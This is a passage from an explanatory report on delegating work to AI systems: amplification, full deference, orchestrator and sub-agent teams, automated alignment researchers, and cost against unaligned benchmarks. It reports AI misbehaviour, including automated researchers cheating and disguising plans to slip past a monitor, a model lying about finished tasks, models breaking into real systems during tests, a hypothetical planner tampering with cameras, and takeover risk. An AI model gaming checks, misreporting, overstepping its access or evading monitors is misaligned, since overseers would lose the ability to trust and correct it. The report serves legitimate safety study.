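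Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and had a reasonable chance of working. However, he objected that AI progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. He also worried that if developers used a misaligned model to build its successor, the model could sabotage the work by aligning the more capable successor to its own aims, then leave it to seize power. He added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to find alignment problems and was not close to leaving the work to models.

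Another participant asked what units Hubinger was using, since any exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chatbot Arena ratings had been rising roughly linearly over time, with smaller gains per release because releases had become more frequent. An index built from many benchmarks also showed steady growth. The best evidence for exponential growth came from the research organisation METR, which found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time, had been doubling at regular intervals.

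The critic argued that even this might mean a constant gap. Suppose the older model succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks and the newer one succeeds half the time at two-hour tasks. If someone splits a two-hour task into two one-hour pieces, the older model gets both right 25% of the time, against 50% for the newer model on the whole task, and this gap would be the same after another doubling. Hubinger replied that people can't always split a task this way, and that the task in question was supervising something smarter than oneself. He also pointed to AI companies' revenue, which was growing exponentially too.

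Computer chess supports the critic's choice of units. Another commenter recalled that hardware became 100 to 1,000 times faster each decade from the 1960s, while chess programs gained only about 400 Elo points per decade. Elo is also more relevant here because a rating difference translates directly into a chance of winning. But a constant gap doesn't make a long chain safe. Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, a 100-point step succeeds 95% of the time, but ten in a row succeed only 58% of the time. If the steps grew to 500 points, each would succeed 64% of the time. For a long chain to remain reliable, overseers would have to gain more from each improvement than the models they supervise.

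The sandwiching study gives the induction less support than the first commenter supposed. Others in the discussion attributed its results to the different strengths of people and AI in 2022. In one of the tasks, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that took 15 to 30 minutes to read. The AI had read the whole story but understood it less well. In one exchange, it quoted a passage to support its answer, and the person saw that the passage supported a different answer. A researcher who had worked on a follow-up study agreed with this explanation of the results. Combining strengths won't help much once an AI is better than people at everything. At that point, iterated amplification is supposed to work by giving the overseer more computing power than the agent it judges, which the study didn't test.

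### Handing over the whole task

In a separate discussion, a critic likened this kind of chain to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. A defender of the plan replied that the people at the bottom would not control those at the top. Each generation would control the next only while testing it, and would then trust it to build the one after that.

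Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers full deference, in which people give up control completely and AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. People could no longer stop these systems if they turned out to be badly misaligned. Redwood Research thinks this carries huge risks and would much prefer more time for safety work, but it expects that rushed developers may have no better option.

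The first trusted systems may not have to be perfect. If they are aligned, wise and competent enough, they might make their successors more so, with later generations correcting the flaws of earlier ones. Redwood Research calls this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". Systems that start outside it would produce successors that drift further from these qualities. The idea resembles Christiano's hope that a corrigible agent will help people make it more corrigible, but it also requires the AI to have good judgement, because a well-meaning system could still cause a disaster by making its successors more capable before it knew how to align them.

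Nobody knows how good a starting point has to be. Redwood Research suggests aiming for systems that match top human experts in safety research and strategic judgement, and that stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work. It advises handing over to the least capable systems that meet this standard, which keeps the gap that people themselves have to bridge as small as possible. Weaker systems are less likely to be scheming and easier to check, and they would still be fast, perhaps more than 30 times as fast as people. They could then take their time deciding whether to trust smarter systems.

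The proposal mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming, which is a large part of the difficulty. It also relies on behavioural tests, although the real work would be very different from anything developers could test. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists. It admits that the basin might not exist, but thinks it more likely that the basin exists and is very hard to reach. It guesses, with a question mark after the figure, that AI systems with a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

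Even without an exact test for the basin, we can work out what a rational person would have to believe before delegating everything. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) analyse a person who must choose between making decisions herself and leaving them to an agent whose beliefs and values she is uncertain about. Universal delegation means that she would rather leave the choice to the agent whatever decision she faces.

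If she and the agent have the same values, this requires what philosophers call total trust. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

E[*X* | the agent expects at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

For instance, if she learns that the agent expects a bus plan to attract at least 10,000 riders, she must then expect at least 10,000 herself. The same must be true of every other quantity. If she would expect a lower value than the agent does for even one quantity, someone could construct a decision that she would do better to make herself.

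If the overseer's and the agent's values may differ, the requirement is stricter still. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the agent must prefer one action to another whenever the overseer would, once she has learned what the agent believes and wants. It isn't enough for the agent to mean well, or to be right more often than she is.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone is about to offer her a bet on it at unknown odds. Her agent is an underconfident forecaster that gives a 60% chance when rain is certain and 40% when there will be none. She should let it decide, because at any odds it will do at least as well as she would without its forecast. She would still disagree with some of its choices. If a bet costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, the agent will refuse even when its forecast is 60%. She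 would accept, because she knows that a 60% forecast from this agent means certain rain.

An agent with different values can also be worth using. In another example, Alice may open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Opening it would lose her $12.50 on average, so she leaves it closed. Bob can rule out one of the four amounts before he decides for her, but he dislikes risk more than she does. If he leaves the box closed whenever he has no preference, his decisions earn her about $23 on average, and she should hire him for any fee below that. Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50 and conclude that she should delegate, but at that price she would do better to leave the box closed.

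An agent may also have opportunities that the person lacks, which the researchers call its reach. In a third example, Alice can choose from three boxes, and Bob can choose from those three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values, but she averages about 67 cents a box and he averages $1.90. Reach can also be harmful, since an AI may have options, such as sophisticated manipulation, that people would rather it didn't have.

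The handover that Redwood Research describes is much closer to universal delegation than to a bet on the weather, because it includes open-ended work whose problems nobody can list in advance. It isn't strictly universal, since it doesn't cover every conceivable decision. The decision model also doesn't account for an agent that improves its own alignment, as systems in the basin would, so it can't show that a handover would fail. It better supports delegating one kind of work at a time. Redwood Research expects this partial deference to come first, with people keeping the strategic decisions, for example, until they trust an AI to make those too.

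## What happens when today's AI systems delegate to other AI systems?

A modest form of partial deference has already begun. When someone gives a research question to a current AI product, one model may split it up and assign the parts to other models without anyone having to approve its instructions. Developers call the model in charge the lead agent or orchestrator.

### How a lead model runs its team

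Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from 2025, describes how Claude's Research feature works.

1. The lead reads the question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, the text a model can read at once. Otherwise it could lose the plan when the window fills up.
2. It creates sub-agents, typically three to five at a time, and writes a brief for each.
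3. The sub-agents search in parallel, each with its own context window, and send back what they find.
4. The lead combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it creates further sub-agents.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answers. A team of agents found them by dividing up the search.

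Much depends on the instructions the lead agent gives its sub-agents. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that each sub-agent needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The lead also needed rules about how much effort to devote to a question, because early versions sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple one.

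Newer systems give the lead more control over its sub-agents. In *AOrchestra* (2026), delegating is one of the lead's ordinary actions, like running a search. The lead creates a sub-agent on the spot by choosing its instructions, context, tools and model. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models lead teams of sub-agents, uses a similar definition. A lead could give easy work to a cheap model or withhold a tool that a sub-agent doesn't need.

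### How this differs from iterated amplification

The lead's job looks much like Hugh's in the personal-assistant example, since both split a task, consult helpers and combine the answers. The main differences are who splits the task and what training rewards.

| Step | Iterated amplification | Typical lead-and-sub-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | A person, or a model that imitates the person | An AI model |
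| Doing the pieces | Copies of the model in training | Copies of the lead, or other models |
| Combining the answers | The person, or the model that imitates the person | The lead model |
| What training rewards | Matching the team's answer or winning its approval | The result of the whole task, sometimes less its cost |
| What training produces | A fast model that can replace the team | A lead that delegates better |

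Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how developers train a lead. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), it learned to direct up to 100 sub-agents with a reward of the form

*r*_perf + λ₁*r*_parallel + λ₂*r*_finish.

The first term scores the result of the whole task. The second encourages the lead to run sub-agents in parallel, and the third encourages it to get subtasks finished. The developers reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ during training until only the result counted. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes a method that trains only the lead, rewarding it for performance, low cost and plans complete enough to carry out.

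These rewards are easy to calculate when a task has a checkable answer, but they don't depend on whether an overseer would have approved of the lead's instructions. MONA was designed to replace this kind of training. It could teach a lead to hide signals in its briefs, much as it taught the model in the loan experiment to hide nationality in its summaries.

Anthropic's account of its Research feature doesn't describe training of this kind. Its engineers improved the team mainly by rewriting the agents' prompts, and they used a language model to grade the reports for accuracy, completeness and source quality. People still noticed, when the automated tests had not, that the early agents tended to choose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers, that ranked lower.

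### Which tasks gain from a team

Anthropic reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work, because the team also did more computing. Anthropic's agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many. In a separate test of web browsing, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

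In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tried to separate the two effects. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and prompts, and let single agents take more steps to make up for working alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, comparing one single-agent design with four kinds of team. The table shows the average results for teams with a lead agent.

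| Task | Success rate of one agent | Success rate of a team with a lead | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

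Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the regulatory news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the lead agent combines their findings. Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step changes what the player can do next. To build a certain kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team given the same task used its budget on messages. It assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

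Teams without a lead sometimes did better. Agents that talked to one another directly beat the single agent by 9.2% on web research and 5.6% on office tasks. In Minecraft, agents that worked separately and had their answers simply joined at the end did 70% worse than one agent. Averaged over every task and every kind of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The software tests used only 20 tasks for each of eight models, so the gap of 1.6 percentage points amounts to fewer than three tasks in 160. The gain in finance and the loss in Minecraft are far larger.

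Kim and colleagues also found a rough rule for predicting when a team helps. Extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and the team still has to coordinate. The rule has exceptions. Adding a lead made results worse on the command-line tasks, even though a single agent scored well below 45% on them. Their full formula correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out cases, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. If the rule holds for newer models, teams will stop helping on many of today's tasks as single agents improve, and will be useful mainly on harder ones.

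There is also a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write *Y* for the correct answer, *C* for everything a single agent can read and *M* for the messages that agents write from it. A standard result in information theory then says that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the text it came from. If a sub-agent reads a company's accounts and reports only that profits rose, the lead can't tell that the rise came from selling a building. A perfect reader of the full accounts would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of the message.

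Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so a good summary can be more useful to them than the original. The result also doesn't apply to material that a single agent never had room to read. Anthropic says its teams of agents do especially well when the information doesn't fit in one context window.

Tran and Kiela tested single agents and five kinds of team on questions that require a chain of several facts. They gave each the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct, compared with 38.0% for a team that debated and 34.2% for a team that solved subtasks in parallel. Some teams did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

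Bigger teams aren't always more efficient either. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that build applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight agents, then more as it grew further, while the team's total token use kept rising.

AI teams do well at broad searches with many separate parts but badly when each step depends on the last. This fits the earlier evidence from people, who also did best when somebody had found pieces of work that made sense on their own.

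### How errors spread

When a team of AI agents fails, the cause is often in how the agents work together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of AI teams running on seven popular software frameworks. The teams often did little better than simpler systems on common benchmarks. The researchers read 150 records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: badly designed roles and instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. They call the second group "inter-agent misalignment", by which they mean poor coordination, not harmful aims.

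*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from teams of AI agents that estimated probabilities for prediction-market questions. In one team, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones forecast confidently without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticised one another's forecasts, but the agent with the correct minority view gave way, and more discussion made the team less accurate.

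Errors are harder to catch when agents have information that the others can't see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists several failures of this kind. A "silent lead" resembles the familiar problem of an agent not asking for clarification when it should. In "delegation without integration", the lead hands out work but doesn't use the results properly. In "scope distortion", the task changes as it passes between agents.

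A lead can stop some errors by checking work before using it. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, giving a single agent a score of 1. Agents that worked separately scored 17.2, agents that talked to one another 7.8, and teams with a lead 4.4. The 17.2 comes from an analysis of the tokens the agents produced and doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks and separate agents failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many. The scores also didn't help predict how well a team would perform once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

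Checking each agent's work doesn't guarantee a good result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as its designers intended, so somebody also has to check the whole system. In Shen and colleagues' consulting teams, for example, managers often left the ethical requirement out of the instructions.

### Automated alignment researchers

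Teams of AI agents have also begun to work on alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave them ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, without a lead model to divide up the work. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard, so each could see what the others had tried and build on it.

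Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each researcher then chose a training method and described it in a short paper before testing it. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data. A second monitor rejected code that didn't match the paper. If the code passed, the researcher trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The researcher then began again in a new session, with notes on what it had already tried.

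The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

If a model began by telling the truth 40% of the time and ended at 85%, the method closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap to 100%. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results. With results of 75%, 75% and 0% on three tests, the ordinary average would be 50%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one test and neglecting another.

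Chen and colleagues report these scores for the winning methods.

| Behaviour | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Gaming a measure of success | 96% |
| Lying under pressure | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Answering harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Letting demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims a source doesn't support | 40% |
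| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs | 26% |

To check whether the agents' methods worked only on the tests they knew about, the researchers hid one further test for each behaviour and kept its data out of the agents' reach. The top method beat the original model on all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they improved behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations tested. But when the researchers had the agents optimise for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to new ones.

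The methods that produced these improvements may also have weakened the models' other abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but they used so few questions that they could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, and for five of the methods the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all ten together probably aren't.

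Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to suggest methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then tested. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, and on average the agents began to outperform the humans after 6.4 hours.

That result is less one-sided than it sounds, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents made about 150 attempts at each behaviour and were judged on the best one, which favours lucky scores. The researchers see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their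 own direction.

A smaller experiment bears on whether a weaker model can align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by one general measure (158 points to 156). Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early Opus model reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the two models were almost equally capable, and the score covered only the same ten behaviours.

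A later check of all 1,601 methods found 39 cases of cheating by the agents. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these became a winning method, although one lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.

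### Why a measurable goal mattered

Unlike most alignment work, the agents' research had a score that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. The agents learned whether an idea worked soon after a half-hour training run, so they could try hundreds and keep the best. People used their judgement earlier, when they chose the ten behaviours and inspected examples from every test before accepting it.

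In this study, people supplied the measures, and the agents optimised for them. Overseer-based designs are meant for almost the opposite situation, in which no good measure exists. The study is strong evidence that AI can speed up alignment work once somebody has found good tests, but it doesn't show how well AI would do without them.

Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider that harder case in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They imagine each generation of AI agents helping to judge whether the next is safe. At each stage, somebody has to combine all the evidence into one estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

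Part of the problem is that researchers can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. Bowkis et al. call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear standard of success and that human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Training agents on people's approval would then favour mistakes that people don't notice.

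Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. According to the paper, models already misreport difficult work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

Even correct research can lead to the wrong conclusion if people combine it badly. In the paper's example, ten studies each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. Here is the effect with invented numbers. Someone starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each study halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to

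1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the studies show nothing and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

about 50 times as high, although no individual study contains a mistake.

The automated researchers' work shows signs of such shared thinking. In 98% of their methods for making models less ready to agree with users, the agents used the same basic approach, taken from a well-known earlier paper. This did no harm, because the hidden test would have exposed a bad method. No comparable test exists for an overall judgement of safety, so developers might learn of a mistake only after releasing the model.

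Bowkis and his co-authors doubt that iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling or debate can solve this in their current form. Splitting a safety assessment into parts still leaves questions on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. These methods also have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Splitting would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. The paper suggests testing such methods on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, so that the results can be compared with a reliable answer.

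### Who has authority over a sub-agent?

Developers also have to decide whose instructions an agent should follow when most of its messages come from other AI systems. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, applies the same roles to people and AI. When Claude directs sub-agents, it acts towards them as a business or user normally does towards Claude, and it should treat what they send back as information, not instructions.

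Under the constitution, if an agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, the receiving agent should treat it only as a report that somebody approved. For example, if a lead tells a sub-agent that the council has agreed to close a bus stop, the sub-agent should look for confirmation before doing anything that would be hard to undo. Claude is also supposed to object when the agents around it, including copies of itself, are heading towards something harmful.

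The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command that ranked OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. The results of tool calls had no authority by default. Under that default, a lead agent that calls a sub-agent as a tool, as in AOrchestra, isn't bound by instructions in the sub-agent's report.

Under these rules, authority would pass from people down to sub-agents, as overseer-based designs require. But the rules describe how developers want models to behave, and training may not fully produce that behavior. The Claude teams that ignored their colleagues' objections are an example.

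Agents may also go too far when they have been given wrong information about their situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A sub-agent similarly depends on its brief, and a lead agent that has misunderstood the situation will pass the mistake on.

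Christiano has become very worried about where current training is heading. At the November 2026 lecture that Field reported, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He argued, as in his criticism of RLHF, that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's judgement, and the automated researchers' 39 attempts at cheating are very far from a takeover. But they are small examples of the behaviour that worries him, and training a lead on results alone gives it the same incentive to cheat.

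## What does overseer-based delegation cost, and can it compete?

Developers train AI systems on results because it's cheap and makes the systems very capable. Any safer method has to compete with the strongest AI that somebody could build with no attention to alignment, which Christiano calls the unaligned benchmark. The further a safe design falls short of this benchmark, the more pressure developers will feel to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

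Christiano likes to keep a particular design in mind, work out how it could cause trouble, and look for a safer variant. The benchmark he described in March 2018 has three parts, which developers train at the same time.

1. A world model learns to predict what the system will observe after each action.
2. A reward model learns to predict the scores people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations. People score the sequences that currently look most promising.
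3. A planner searches through possible actions, much as AlphaZero searches through chess moves, and learns to propose those that lead to high scores.

This system could plan for a city by testing millions of routes and timetables in its world model and keeping whichever the reward model scores highest. Nobody would have to split up the work or understand the plan. Christiano thought such a system might decisively outcompete people if its networks were powerful enough.

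He also thinks it would be unsafe. Once the plans are too complicated to follow, people can score only the predicted observations, such as footage from station cameras. The planner can make the footage look good by running the trains well or by tampering with the cameras, and tampering is often easier. People could instead score whether they are still in control, but they can see only whether they appear to be. Even an AI of human ability could secretly arrange for an outside hacker to corrupt the cameras. Developers could penalize each trick they discover, but the system might then have no way to control the cameras except by overpowering the people who run them.

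Christiano hoped to build a safe version that worked nearly as well, using amplification to improve people's judgement without much overhead. A critic suggested that researchers first find an aligned AI, however inefficient. Christiano was willing to relax the efficiency requirement but not drop it, because he expected a design that ignored efficiency to face quite different difficulties. If efficiency didn't matter, a fast imitation of one person might count as a solution.

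### The benchmark in late 2026

The benchmark is hypothetical, since the leading developers all do some alignment work, but their strongest models give a rough idea of it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced an unreleased model's results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

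Almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000, and point out that this amount of computing rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used earlier. If the average leaves out failed attempts, and those cost as much as the successes, each result cost about 11 times as much (4,000 ÷ 372), or $1,000 to $11,000. The zeta function paper came from a different procedure and probably cost far more.

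Developers train models like this largely on problems whose answers a program can check, and mathematics has plenty of them. So the benchmark has risen most in a field where human overseers have the least to add. No program can check a transit plan the way a proof checker checks a proof, so a model's success in mathematics is weaker evidence of how well it would plan a city's buses. An overseer-based design could be too expensive for proving theorems and still be the best way to plan bus routes.

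### Where the extra cost comes from

Human judgements are the most obvious expense. In the 2018 puzzle experiments, a program stood in for the person and answered up to 24,000 questions per puzzle. At fifteen minutes per question, a person would need 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work, to teach one narrow skill. A large company could afford that. Hubinger notes that the model can take the person's place in some fixed share of cases, or whenever it is confident. If it handled 95% of them, the person would have 300 hours of work. The number of human judgements should therefore fall as AI improves, but the remaining ones will be those the model finds hardest, and each may take an expert much longer.

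People have very little to judge when a program can check the rest. OpenAI released many of its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long. Someone who wants to rely on the result has to confirm that those lines express it correctly, but doesn't have to read the other 199 pages.

Training also takes more computation. The best figure is still the rough doubling in the 2018 experiments, which used toy puzzles and small models. The overall increase depends on how much of the training uses amplification. Suppose a developer spends 90% of its computing on ordinary training and uses amplification for the rest. If amplification doubles the cost of that part, the total becomes

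0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1

times as much. If it multiplies the cost by ten, the total is 1.9 times as much. Faster chips don't reduce this ratio, because they make a rival's training cheaper too. It falls only if the overseer needs less help for each judgement, or if developers can reserve amplification for a smaller part of the training.

In principle, the finished system costs nothing extra to run, because distillation replaces the team with a single model. A team that can't be distilled costs more. Anthropic's teams of research agents use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. A tree of 19,531 copies, each thinking for as long as OpenAI's model did on an average result, would cost roughly $2 million to $20 million per question. Better models will reduce this cost if they can learn to do in one pass what used to take a team, but the saving is lost if the overseer trusts only the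 team's slower process.

Delay is harder to reduce. Redwood Research expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to hand over safely, and faster AI does little to shorten that. Suppose people need 90 days for their checks, and the AI has to do work that would take a person a year. An AI 20 times as fast as a person finishes in 18 days, for a total of 108 days. One 500 times as fast finishes in less than a day, but the total is still about 91 days. The human checks then make up 99% of the delay, up from 83%.

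Finally, an overseer may refuse work that it can't judge. OpenAI's release of mathematical results gives a rough idea of how much sound work this could exclude. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, so an overseer that accepted only those would have accepted about 156 results and rejected 216. Most of the rejected results were probably sound, since OpenAI had withdrawn only three proofs by then and 14 others had needed repairs.

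This cost is probably falling in mathematics. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported that the field was changing because AI could "autoformalize" proofs, or translate ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can check. There is no such translation for a legal contract or a particle accelerator that relies on physics nobody understands. In work like that, an overseer whose judgement doesn't improve will have to refuse more as AI gets further ahead.

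### How much slower is too slow?

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the limits of this approach in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky worked out that imitating a person with a million cross-checked predictors would take a million times as much computation as using one.

The scheme would also need an enormous amount of human work. Yudkowsky estimated that about seven million checks would produce odds of 1,000 to 1 against one dishonest predictor. But with a million predictors making different bets, about a thousand could gain that much of an advantage by luck, so he doubled the estimate to 14 million. If each check takes one person a day, the work would take 56,000 person-years at 250 days a year. He wasn't sure of the calculation and thought the scheme might need that many checks for every bad predictor. Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed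 number of checks per bad predictor would be enough.

Yudkowsky said he would take more interest in a scheme with a slowdown of "more like 20-1", because he didn't think any project could be a million times more efficient than its rivals. Christiano was stricter about his own proposal, and thought that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". He explained that the plan didn't require the million predictors, which he had offered as one possible approach. A single model might be able to represent them all implicitly, he said, though by then he was pessimistic about that version too.

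Neither of them calculated his limit, but we can translate a slowdown into a delay. Suppose the cost of building a system with a given ability halves every six months, which is an invented rate. A developer whose method costs *k* times as much as a rival's, and who has the same budget, will reach that ability later by

6 × log₂ *k* months.

| Slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | 20 months |
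| 20 times | 26 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 10 years |

On these assumptions, Yudkowsky's limit allows only six months more than the slowdown Christiano thought almost hopeless. Their disagreement about the threshold therefore matters less than whether a real design would need twice or ten times the resources. The puzzle experiments are too small to settle that.

### Hubinger's assessment

In 2020, Hubinger compared several amplification designs on training cost and the usefulness of the finished systems. His assessments were informed guesses, and he presented most of them as open questions.

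| Design | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Probably good for work that is mostly thinking, but not for fine motor control | Good if people can always split hard tasks into easier ones |
| Approval-based amplification | Possibly better, since judging is usually easier than doing | Better if people recognise good ideas they couldn't have had, worse if bad ideas win approval |
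| Recursive reward modelling | Needs feedback but no demonstrations, and can reward actions that pay off later | Can learn long-term strategies, but the models might compete for control of the result |
| Amplification with an added reinforcement-learning goal | A richer training signal, but developers must also run the environment that supplies it | Depends on how closely the model must keep to imitation |
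| Amplification alongside a separate reinforcement-learning agent | Few restrictions on the agent, but developers have to train two models | Much like imitative amplification, if training gives the most weight to imitation |

In the last design, developers use the separate agent only during training. They train the amplified model to explain the agent well enough for a person to predict what the agent will do, then discard the agent and deploy the model. Hubinger thought in 2020 that teaching one model to predict another was already fairly practical.

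Safety checks can make any of these designs more expensive. If developers inspect the model only occasionally, it may never be transparent enough to pass, and training stalls. They can instead train it to pass, which takes more checking but makes success more likely. Hubinger warned that such a model might learn to satisfy the check without having the property the check was meant to detect. In a similar case from Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned after training accidentally penalised its written reasoning.

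As he expected, models that begin by imitating human text have since become very good at intellectual work. But developers then train the strongest ones with rewards, which suggests that imitation alone would not match the benchmark on hard reasoning. This favours the designs that use approval or reinforcement learning, though Hubinger found it harder to show that these would be safe.

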